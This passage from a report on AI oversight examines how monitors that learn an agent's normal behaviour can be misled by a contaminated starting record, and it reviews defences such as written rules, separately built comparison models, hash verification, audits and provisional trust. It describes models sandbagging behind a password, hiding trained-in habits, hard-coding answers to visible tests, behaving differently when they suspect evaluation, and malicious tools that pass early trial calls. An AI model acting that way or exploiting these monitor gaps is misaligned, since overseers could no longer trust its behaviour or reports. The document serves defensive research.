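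Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and an agent that handles purchase requests, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs for each. Used alone as a judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3 missed 67 of the 300 abnormal clinic runs, but it missed only 11 as part of TraceAegis. On purchase requests, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences and 130 of the 150 with a familiar sequence but a wrong condition.

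These are good results, but false alarms could be a problem in practice. At the reported clinic rates, about ten of every 300 harmless runs would trigger a false alarm. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, operators would see about 35 false alarms for each true alarm.

The researchers assumed the past runs were normal and did not test contaminated ones. The design suggests that even one bad run could matter, because new data can add relations between tools but never remove them. In an exercise at a technology company, staff attacked an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. One attack made the agent write its report before running its final checks, and TraceAegis detected the reversed order. If a single past run had contained the same reversal, the method would have put the two steps on the same level and accepted them in either order. The system-call database of Forrest and colleagues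 has the same weakness.

The written conditions may be more robust, because Liu and colleagues instruct the language model to keep conditions that appear in most examples and to drop outliers. A rare bad example might therefore have no effect, but a habit present in most past runs would become a rule.

### Trust after five calls or seven days

Other monitors watch the tools an agent relies on. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and the MCP servers it uses and checks each server in three ways.

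Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield sends it invented inputs, and a language model judges whether the results fit the tools' descriptions. When the agent makes a real call, the server runs in an environment that limits which files and network addresses it can reach and records what it does. The third check, the only one that learns a baseline, treats the first five calls as the server's usual behaviour. After every three further calls, a language model compares recent activity with those five and rates the drift from 1 to 5.

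The instructions for this rating tell the model that a change alone is not malicious, and that a high score requires a conflict with the tool's description or a risky side effect. The model can therefore use some knowledge from outside the baseline. But its task is to rate drift, and a server that has copied private files since its first call may not show any drift.

Zhou and colleagues ran the drift check in only one of their six groups of tests. That group contained 16 servers that behaved well at first and turned malicious at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth calls. Without MCPShield, every attack succeeded. MCPShield stopped an average of 79% to 98% of them, depending on which of six language models the agent used. The other two checks accounted for most of that, and the drift check for between 1% and 27%.

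Some servers failed the check before first use, when they were supposed to be behaving well. With the model Qwen3-235B, MCPShield rejected 24% of the servers at this stage, but it also rejected 29% of harmless servers in a separate test. Some of its apparent successes may therefore come from a general tendency to reject servers. In any run where the switch came at the fifth call, the last call of the baseline would already have been malicious. Zhou and colleagues don't report those runs separately, so their effect is unknown.

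The other five groups contained malicious servers without this delayed switch, and the researchers turned off the drift check for them. Across all six groups, MCPShield raised the average share of attacks stopped from 10% to 95%. This is evidence that checks against a description or a list of permissions can catch a server that is malicious from the start, but it provides no evidence on whether a learned baseline could.

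Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, propose a longer probation. They work at Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile phone networks. In these networks, one supplier's agent may depend on another supplier's tool. A new tool starts in a state called "Learning", with a trust score of 100. By default it becomes "Trusted" after at least seven days with fewer than two anomalies. During that week it may change network settings, under closer monitoring than usual.

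If the tool causes trouble later, it moves step by step to "Monitored", "Restricted" (it may only read data) and "Revoked". The score is 100 minus a weighted sum of penalties. In the researchers' example, a faulty update leads a tool to recommend antenna settings that deviate from the approved ones by 60% of the permitted maximum. With a weight of 0.3, this lowers the score by 18 points. A drop in network performance takes off another 10 and an anomaly 3, which leaves 69, just below the threshold of 70 for a trusted tool.

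Several of these penalties don't depend on how the tool first behaved. An operator approves the range of settings, and the tool's registration states which parts of the network it may touch. A tool that broke either limit on its first day would lose points at once. But the penalty for inconsistency counts recent recommendations that differ from one another, so a tool that gave the same bad advice every time would not receive it.

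The proposal also includes a retrospective review in case the system trusted a tool for too long. When a tool loses trust, the system lists every change the tool made in the past 72 hours and traces which services those changes affected. In the example, the list contains 847 changes to 12 radio cells, which affected three network slices (virtual networks that share the same equipment). The operator can then reverse the most damaging changes instead of all of them.

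The default review period is shorter than the learning period. If a tool was faulty from its first day and lost trust at the end of its tenth, the default review would cover days eight to ten and miss the week in which the tool came to be trusted. Operators can set a longer period, and for a new tool it would make sense to start from the first day. The researchers' simulations measure how quickly warnings reach other suppliers and how far the damage spreads, which matters only once someone has noticed the fault.

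### When the investigators use the same baseline

Whether a second stage of review catches what a contaminated baseline misses depends on what the reviewers compare the evidence with. In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for intruders on ordinary computers rather than monitoring AI agents. Its reviewers are a team of AI agents that investigate its alarms.

The detector learns how each kind of program, file or network connection usually behaves. It represents each example as a point in a high-dimensional space. For each kind, it finds the centre of the examples and draws a sphere around it that contains at least 98% of them. It raises an alarm if a new example falls outside the sphere for its kind or lies closer to the centre of another kind. The second condition would catch a program that has a web server's name but behaves like a file-search tool.

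Yan and colleagues assume that the system can collect these examples during a short clean period. A little contamination might do limited harm, because each centre averages everything with the same name. One compromised copy of a program could still stand out among many uncompromised ones, as in Denning's comparison of new users with a group, but not if every copy were compromised.

On one set of records from a US military research exercise, the detector flagged 71 of 118 items involved in attacks and 6,574 of about 699,000 harmless ones. One of the AI agents then checks each flagged item against similar behaviour and items of the same kind in the library of clean examples. When the researchers removed this lookup entirely, the agent kept mistaking harmless oddities for attacks, and the investigation grew until it ran out of computing resources.

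If the library contained the intruder's activity, the detector might raise no alarm. Even if it did, the investigating agent could find a matching example labelled as harmless and dismiss the alarm. The researchers didn't test a contaminated library. Detection remained stable when they tested an attacker who hides malicious activity among harmless-looking actions, but the library in that test was clean. They acknowledge that a clean period may be hard to obtain when an operator already suspects a compromise.

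### Good behaviour at the start

A baseline can also mislead because the early behaviour was better than what came later. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tools that behave plausibly while an agent is getting to know them and do harm only later. Here the agent itself judges the tools by their early behaviour.

Their benchmark contains 1,970 episodes. In each, the agent tries a tool three times and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool looks the same from outside as a harmless one and becomes harmful only if the final call meets a hidden condition. For example, a web search tool becomes harmful if the agent asks it to export results with cross-checking turned off. The researchers paired malicious episodes with closely matching safe ones, so a defence can't do well by rejecting everything that looks important.

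Two existing safeguards, ToolShield and GuardAgent, let every malicious final call through. GPT-5.4, which judged the full record, let through 22% of the malicious calls and rejected 80% of the harmless ones. The researchers then trained smaller language models to judge the final call alongside a summary of the trial calls, including any warnings or inconsistencies. The best version let through 4.2% of the malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of the harmless ones. In a test with unfamiliar kinds of tools, the method let through 2.4% of the malicious calls but rejected 25.5% of the harmless ones.

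A version that used only the final call, without the history, rejected 89% of the harmless calls, compared with 19% for the same model with both. But the defence had two advantages that a monitor often lacks. It learned from labelled examples of malicious and harmless calls, and the malicious tools could behave suspiciously during the trial. In one published example, two of the three trial calls produced a warning about inconsistent data. The defence would have much less evidence against a tool that gave three faultless answers.

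An AI model might also behave differently while someone is testing it, so records from tests before deployment may be a misleading baseline, even though the developer controls the conditions and people have often reviewed the results. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a model it tested often considered that it might be under evaluation.

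This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently as a result. A model can suspect a test and carry on as usual, and if it suspects tests just as often in deployment, it may behave similarly in both. But if the suspicion makes it more careful, the test records show how it acts when it thinks someone is checking. Tests can also be unrepresentative because they tend to be shorter than real work and may use simulated tools.

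If a model behaves well in tests and badly in deployment, a frozen baseline from the tests could in principle expose the difference. But many harmless things also change in deployment, such as the tasks, tools and users, and these changes can cause false alarms. If operators responded by relearning the baseline from deployment records, it would include any misbehaviour already in them.

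## Ways to check the starting point in AI oversight

Relearning a baseline is safe only if someone first compares the agent's behaviour with something other than the agent's own record. A company can write rules before deploying the agent, compare the agent with a separately built system, check its files against known good copies, or have investigators examine it. The company can also limit what the agent may do while the monitor learns and keep enough evidence to correct the baseline later.

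### Rules written in advance

Forrest and colleagues learned the normal behaviour of Unix programs with administrator rights by recording their runs. A project at the University of California, Davis, monitored the same kind of program without learning anything. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes how people wrote a specification of what each program should do, based on its purpose and the site's security policy. A monitor then read the audit trail and reported any action that broke the specification.

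For example, a specification might let a printing program read the print queue and send data to the printer, but forbid it to change the password file. If an intruder had tampered with the program before monitoring began, the program's first attempt to change that file would still break the rule.

Ko reports that a prototype detected several known attacks immediately. This is weak evidence, because it includes no false-alarm rate and the researchers chose programs with known problems. Checking a program against a specification also can't catch harm that the specification permits, such as a printing program sending a confidential document to the wrong printer.

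Many AI agents rely on skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as deploying a service. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a system that extracts a "contract" from a skill, listing the outside conditions the skill needs in order to work, and then checks whether those conditions still hold. The contract includes a required version of a software package, but not a version number that only appears in a comment.

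Sorting the conditions in this way greatly reduced false alarms. SkillGuard raised none in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, whereas a simpler check of every address and version number had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard caught 76% of known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. In a trial on 49 real skills, it flagged 14, including 12 of the 22 on the researchers' list of outdated skills.

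However, SkillGuard takes the contract from the skill itself and assumes that the skill was once valid. Suppose a malicious skill contains instructions for the agent to upload its work to an attacker's server. SkillGuard would probably list the server's address as a condition to check, and report a problem only if the server went offline. Catching a skill that is bad from the start requires rules from someone other than its author.

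The better evidence for fixed standards on AI systems comes from MCPShield. Its checks against descriptions and permissions stopped most servers that were malicious from the start, but also rejected many harmless ones.

### Comparison with something built separately

A written standard doesn't help if people examine a different program from the one that runs. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) demonstrated this with a compiler, which translates the source code people write into the binary code a computer runs.

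Thompson changed a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and inserted a secret password into the binary. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever someone recompiled it. He could then delete both changes from the source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

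Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that intrusion detection doesn't easily catch this, because the compiler does what everyone expects, which is to read source code and produce binary code. Wheeler's remedy uses a second compiler, T, to check the suspect compiler, A:

1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result X.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
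3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A usually differ bit for bit because different compilers produced them. But if the source code accurately describes A, both should translate any program in the same way, so Y should match A exactly. If A contains hidden code that reinserts itself, Y will lack that code and the comparison will fail. Before any of this, the tester has A compile its own source code to check that it can reproduce itself.

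T may contain malicious code of its own, as long as that code doesn't affect this test in the same way as the code hidden in A. If an attacker had put the same hidden change into both compilers, A would pass the test. Wheeler therefore recommends a compiler with a different history, ideally one that A has never compiled.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used gcc as the second compiler. A match proves only that the source code and the binary correspond, so people still have to check the source code for malicious instructions. Wheeler also warns that an attacker could add such instructions to one release and delete them from the next, leaving a hidden copy in the binary. Repeating the test on every release is safest.

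Language models don't allow an exact match of this kind. Two developers who train models separately will get different weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and the models will give different answers for many harmless reasons. Repeating a training run exactly would prove only that the weights came from the stated data, and training on that data could still give the model a bad habit.

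People can instead compare how models behave, but this is less conclusive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this approach in a game about sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The investigating team could compare all five with a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. Reading and comparing answers did not reliably expose the sandbagging models, because the first team had trained them to imitate a model that really was weaker.

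Separately built models may also share a fault, for example because they learned from the same text or their developers rewarded the same shortcuts. In a hypothetical case, a company checks model A for bad habits by comparing it with model B. A perfect comparison would expose 90% of A's bad habits if B shared 10% of them, but only 20% if B shared 80%, however many tasks the company ran. Requesting an SSH key from several network locations has the same weakness when all the routes pass through one attacker.

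### An outside check of the first measurements

*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) proposes a system in which an outside party checks the initial record before anyone relies on it. The system protects a confidential virtual machine, a rented computer in a data centre. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the data centre's owner can't read it.

A small monitor runs in a protected part of the machine, with more authority than the operating system. When the machine starts, the monitor hashes each program as it loads, but doesn't block anything yet. It sends the hashes to an outside party that the customer trusts, which compares them with its own reference values. If they match, the outside party signs a policy listing the programs that may run. Once the monitor installs the policy, it can block any program whose hash isn't listed.

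The policy is tied to the exact state that the outside party checked. For each event, the monitor writes a log record, hashes it and updates a stored value *v* by the rule

*v* ← Hash(*v* ‖ hash of the new record),

where ‖ means that one string of data follows the other. If someone deletes, changes or reorders a record in a copy of the log, a recalculation gives a different final value. The signed policy can contain the expected value of *v*, so that the monitor refuses the policy if the machine has reached some other state. The policy also has a version number, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old one.

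This is stricter than Tripwire, where the administrator who creates the first record also decides whether the system is clean. But a back door in the supplier's own copy, as with SolarWinds, would match the reference value. The design also depends on the operating system to pass on every request to load a program, so an intruder who controlled that part might avoid the check.

Mao and Chang measured how much longer programs took to start with the policy in force. A 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long because the monitor had more to hash. This delay occurs when a program starts, not throughout its run. They argue for the system's security from its design and don't report any attacks on the prototype.

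They also did not test PS-UIE on AI agents, where it would need additions. It checks program files and shared libraries, but a model's weights and instructions are data. Many agent programs are in effect data too, because the computer reads them as text through a language such as Python. A company could hash all of these and compare the results with the supplier's values. A match would prove that the company had received the model the supplier intended to send, but that model could still have learned bad behavior in training.

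### Audits for hidden behaviour

To find habits of that kind, someone has to examine the model itself. In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested whether people could do this when a model had learned to conceal its aim. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

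One model is a small sample, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, into a language model, each in four ways. They also trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

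The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the most useful extra tool. That tool had another model write the openings of many varied texts, which the suspect model then continued without its usual chat format. The continuations sometimes revealed what the suspect model had learned. Tools that inspected the suspect model's activations helped less.

Results depended strongly on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and were then trained with a penalty for confessing. On these, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a model that acquired a bad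 behaviour naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think that narrow, deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find.

The agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in ordinary answers. This is encouraging for operators who need to check a baseline, because a learned baseline is most likely to miss constant habits like these. The agent had more trouble with a model that gave people only positive feedback if they said they worked at Anthropic. It rarely found this behaviour until it had a tool that made the model write the user's messages. The model then invented users from Anthropic, and the agent followed up on that clue.

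How much a clean audit should reassure an operator depends on the share of hidden bad habits the audit catches. Suppose one model in five has such a habit and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the chance that this model has one from 20% to about 14% if the audit catches 35.5% of habits, or to just under 10% if it catches 58%. AuditBench can't test the assumption about false alarms, because every model in it had a hidden behaviour.

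In the sandbagging game, the investigators spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and falsely accused all three harmless ones of sandbagging, partly because the other team had given the harmless models odd habits as decoys. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, they got two of the five right.

The game's most useful result was that training on a single correctly answered test question made every sandbagging model perform at its full ability. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that the game involved few models and one investigating team, and that the opponents trained their models specifically to deceive that team. This made the task harder than looking for an unplanned habit that nobody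 has tried to hide.

### Known misbehaviour as a test of the monitor

Besides auditing the agent, an operator can test the monitor by planting misbehaviour that it ought to catch. Barreno and colleagues suggested something similar in 2006 for detectors with doubtful training data. To test a monitor for AI agents, the tester could have a scripted agent send a file of fake passwords to an outside address from a separate copy of the company's systems. The tester knows what happened, so if the monitor raises no alert, it has clearly failed.

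Testers should plant mild misbehaviour as well as dramatic misbehaviour, because a monitor with a compromised baseline may still catch the dramatic cases. In the outbound-call example, an agent that misbehaved on 20% of its learning days raised the alarm threshold to 39 calls. A planted day with 100 calls would set off the alarm and make the monitor look sound, but a day with 30 calls would pass unnoticed, and the operator would learn from the miss that something was wrong with the baseline. Testers should also keep all planted cases out of the baseline.

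The number of planted cases limits what the operator can conclude. If the monitor catches all of 30 independent cases, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 10% of cases of that kind. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. Neither result applies to kinds of misbehaviour the tester didn't think of.

Anthropic let a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal systems for monitoring and securing agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities. This is evidence that planted attacks can find weaknesses in real monitors of AI agents, but nobody seems to have tested whether they can find a contaminated baseline.

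### Assessors inside AI companies

Most customers can't inspect a model's training data, although the audit game run by Marks and colleagues suggests this access makes a large difference. Outside assessors who work inside an AI company might get that access. They could also examine earlier versions of a model to find out when a habit appeared.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. Some of the most serious risks arise while a company uses the model internally before release, and others depend on whether the company's monitors cover all of that use. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument applies well to the problem of starting points because an assessor who sees only the finished model has no earlier record to compare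 it with.

Several such arrangements began in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access like an employee's for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work under agreed protocols. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

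The work is labour-intensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, or 24 person-months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests capture behaviours such as deception. That review is relevant to starting points because a company may use its own test results as its record of good behaviour.

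These pilots have only just begun and have no results yet. An earlier assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), illustrates one limit. It concerns the speed of research, not hidden behaviour, but the assessors had unusually deep access. They could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know how much evidence is missing but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

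The developer's assessors also can't check what happens to an agent after a customer installs it. They don't see the customer's tools, settings or shared instructions, any of which may already be compromised when the customer's monitor starts to learn what is normal.

### Provisional trust

An operator who can't rule out that an agent is already compromised can treat the first baseline as provisional. This means giving the agent few permissions while the monitor learns, keeping the raw logs, and setting an expiry date for the baseline. These measures limit the damage a compromised agent can do and make a bad baseline easier to correct, but they don't identify a compromised agent.

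Limiting an agent's permissions while the monitor learns also limits what the baseline covers. If the agent can only read files during that period, the baseline contains no examples of normal file writes. Once the agent gets permission to write, the monitor will either raise many false alarms or need to learn again, so each new permission raises the trust-on-first-use problem again. The operator can manage this by adding permissions one at a time and checking the new activity before it enters the baseline.

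Raw logs matter because an operator can't remove individual days from a statistical summary. Suppose the outbound-call monitor stored only a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 8.2. If the operator later learned that the agent had contacted an attacker's server on some days, they couldn't tell from those two numbers which days to remove. With the full log, they could search for the server's address, remove the affected days and recalculate the threshold.

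The logs have to go back to the start of the learning period. The SolarWinds back door went undiscovered for about nine months, so a company that kept its logs for three months would have lost the record of the first contact. A 72-hour review, Ericsson's default, would cover even less. Long storage costs money and adds risk, because an agent's logs may contain source code, passwords and private messages. The agent must also be unable to alter the logs. A chained log like the one in PS-UIE would expose changes to an exported copy if the agent couldn't control the program that writes the log.

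An expiry date forces someone to decide whether to keep using the baseline, unless the software automatically relearns it on that date. New evidence should also prompt an earlier review. For example, when a public database listed postmark-mcp as malicious, a company that had recorded which package versions were running during each learning period could have immediately found the affected baselines.

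Assessments of AI companies already come with something like an expiry date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, with access to each company's most capable internal models at that time. Its findings describe those models, so a company that has since replaced them needs a new assessment. But no one appears to have tested expiry dates, or provisional trust as a whole, on monitors that learn an AI agent's behaviour. The arguments for both are based on how such monitors work and on experience with other software.

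### Admitting a coding agent

An invented company wants an AI agent to write code for it. The monitor will learn for 30 days and then freeze its baseline, which expires on day 120. Three things might go wrong:

- The agent has a habit from training. When it can see the tests for a program, it sometimes writes code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.
- On day 12, the agent installs an updated package that sends the company's access keys to an outside server every night.
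- On day 60, someone alters the agent's shared instructions. The agent then copies a little more of the company's source code each week into a public project, on the same code-hosting site that the company uses for its own work.

Before day 1, the company writes a short list of permitted network addresses and a set of tests that the agent can't read. The company compares hashes of the agent's program, packages and instructions with approved values, and has an investigator audit the model. It also gives the same 50 tasks to another developer's model. During the first 30 days, the agent can propose changes to the code, but only a person can accept them. The logs go to a server that the agent can't reach.

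| Check | Cheating on tests, from day 1 | Bad package, from day 12 | Altered instructions, from day 60 | Tested on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | The unseen tests expose it | Blocked, unless the keys go to a permitted address | Missed, because the site is permitted | Yes, on malicious tools |
| Second model | Exposed, unless both models cheat | Exposed only if the second model runs later without the package | Exposed only if the second model runs later with the original instructions | Yes, for sandbagging, with poor results |
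| Verified files | Missed, because the files are genuine | Blocked, unless someone approved the update | Caught, if the monitor rechecks the file | No |
| Audit before day 1 | May find it | Too early | Too early | Yes, on models with planted habits |
| Planted tests on day 30 | May show that the monitor accepts it | May show that the monitor accepts it | May show whether the monitor would notice it | On agent monitors, but not for contaminated baselines |
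| Provisional trust | Limits the harm | Limits the harm, and the logs allow a correction | The expiry date prompts a new check | No |

The unseen tests are probably a better check for cheating than the audit. One of the behaviours in AuditBench was writing fixed answers to test cases into code. Some investigators had a tool that pointed to programming problems inside the model, but still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit. A program that only has answers to the visible tests will usually fail the unseen ones, whoever is investigating.

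The bad package is the hardest case for a one-time check. Suppose the company learns about it on day 40. It can use the logs to confirm that the contact began on day 12, discard the learning days from then on, and replace the stolen keys. Only 11 of the original 30 days remain, so the company needs new learning days after removing the package. If it had kept only the finished baseline, it would have to start over.

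The altered instructions arrive after the baseline is frozen, so the monitor has a fair chance of detecting the extra copying, though this may take weeks if the amount grows slowly. The edit would be revealed the next time the monitor compared the instruction file's hash with the approved value.

### Incomplete rules and expensive audits

Written rules can be useful even though nobody will foresee everything an agent might do. The company in the example didn't foresee that the agent could leak code through a permitted site, but it can still forbid the few actions that would do the most damage, require approval for anything unlisted, and leave the remaining activity to the learned monitor. Lists can also improve with use. When Fan and colleagues increased the number of patterns in SkillGuard's simplest search from 7 to 15, the search found 78% of real changes instead of 45%, still without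 false alarms.

This reply works well for actions with a clear boundary, such as opening a file or contacting an address. Few people could write a rule that separates flattery from deserved praise, so the reply works less well for matters of judgement such as flattery or careless advice, where audits have a better record.

Repeated audits take a lot of labor, though. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, a company with ten agents that each get a new model every month would need 5,760 hours a year, roughly the work of three full-time employees. Even with that much time per model, the investigators in the game got most of their answers wrong.

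Sharing the checks can reduce the total work. Wheeler expected few people to test their own compilers, and suggested that trusted organisations could do it and publish the hashes of the versions that passed. Assessors could likewise examine a model once for all its customers, who would then only have to check that they had received the same model. Each customer would still need to examine its own tools and instructions, and a mistake by the assessors would affect everyone who relied on them.

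Automated investigators can also check the starting point. The one in AuditBench stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, or around 19,000 words, and generating that much text costs far less than a week of an expert's time. Stronger models may do better than the small one in that study. A company could afford to run such an audit whenever the model changed, and save human investigators for agents with dangerous permissions.

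Running the same audit again is a poor use of the savings because it tends to miss the same things. Using ordinary conversation, the AuditBench agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries from a separate testing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deferring habit in 41. If the runs were independent, two audits by conversation would find the deferring habit 46% of the time, while one audit of each kind would find it 74% of the time. The chance of finding the concern for animal welfare would fall from almost 100% to 97%.
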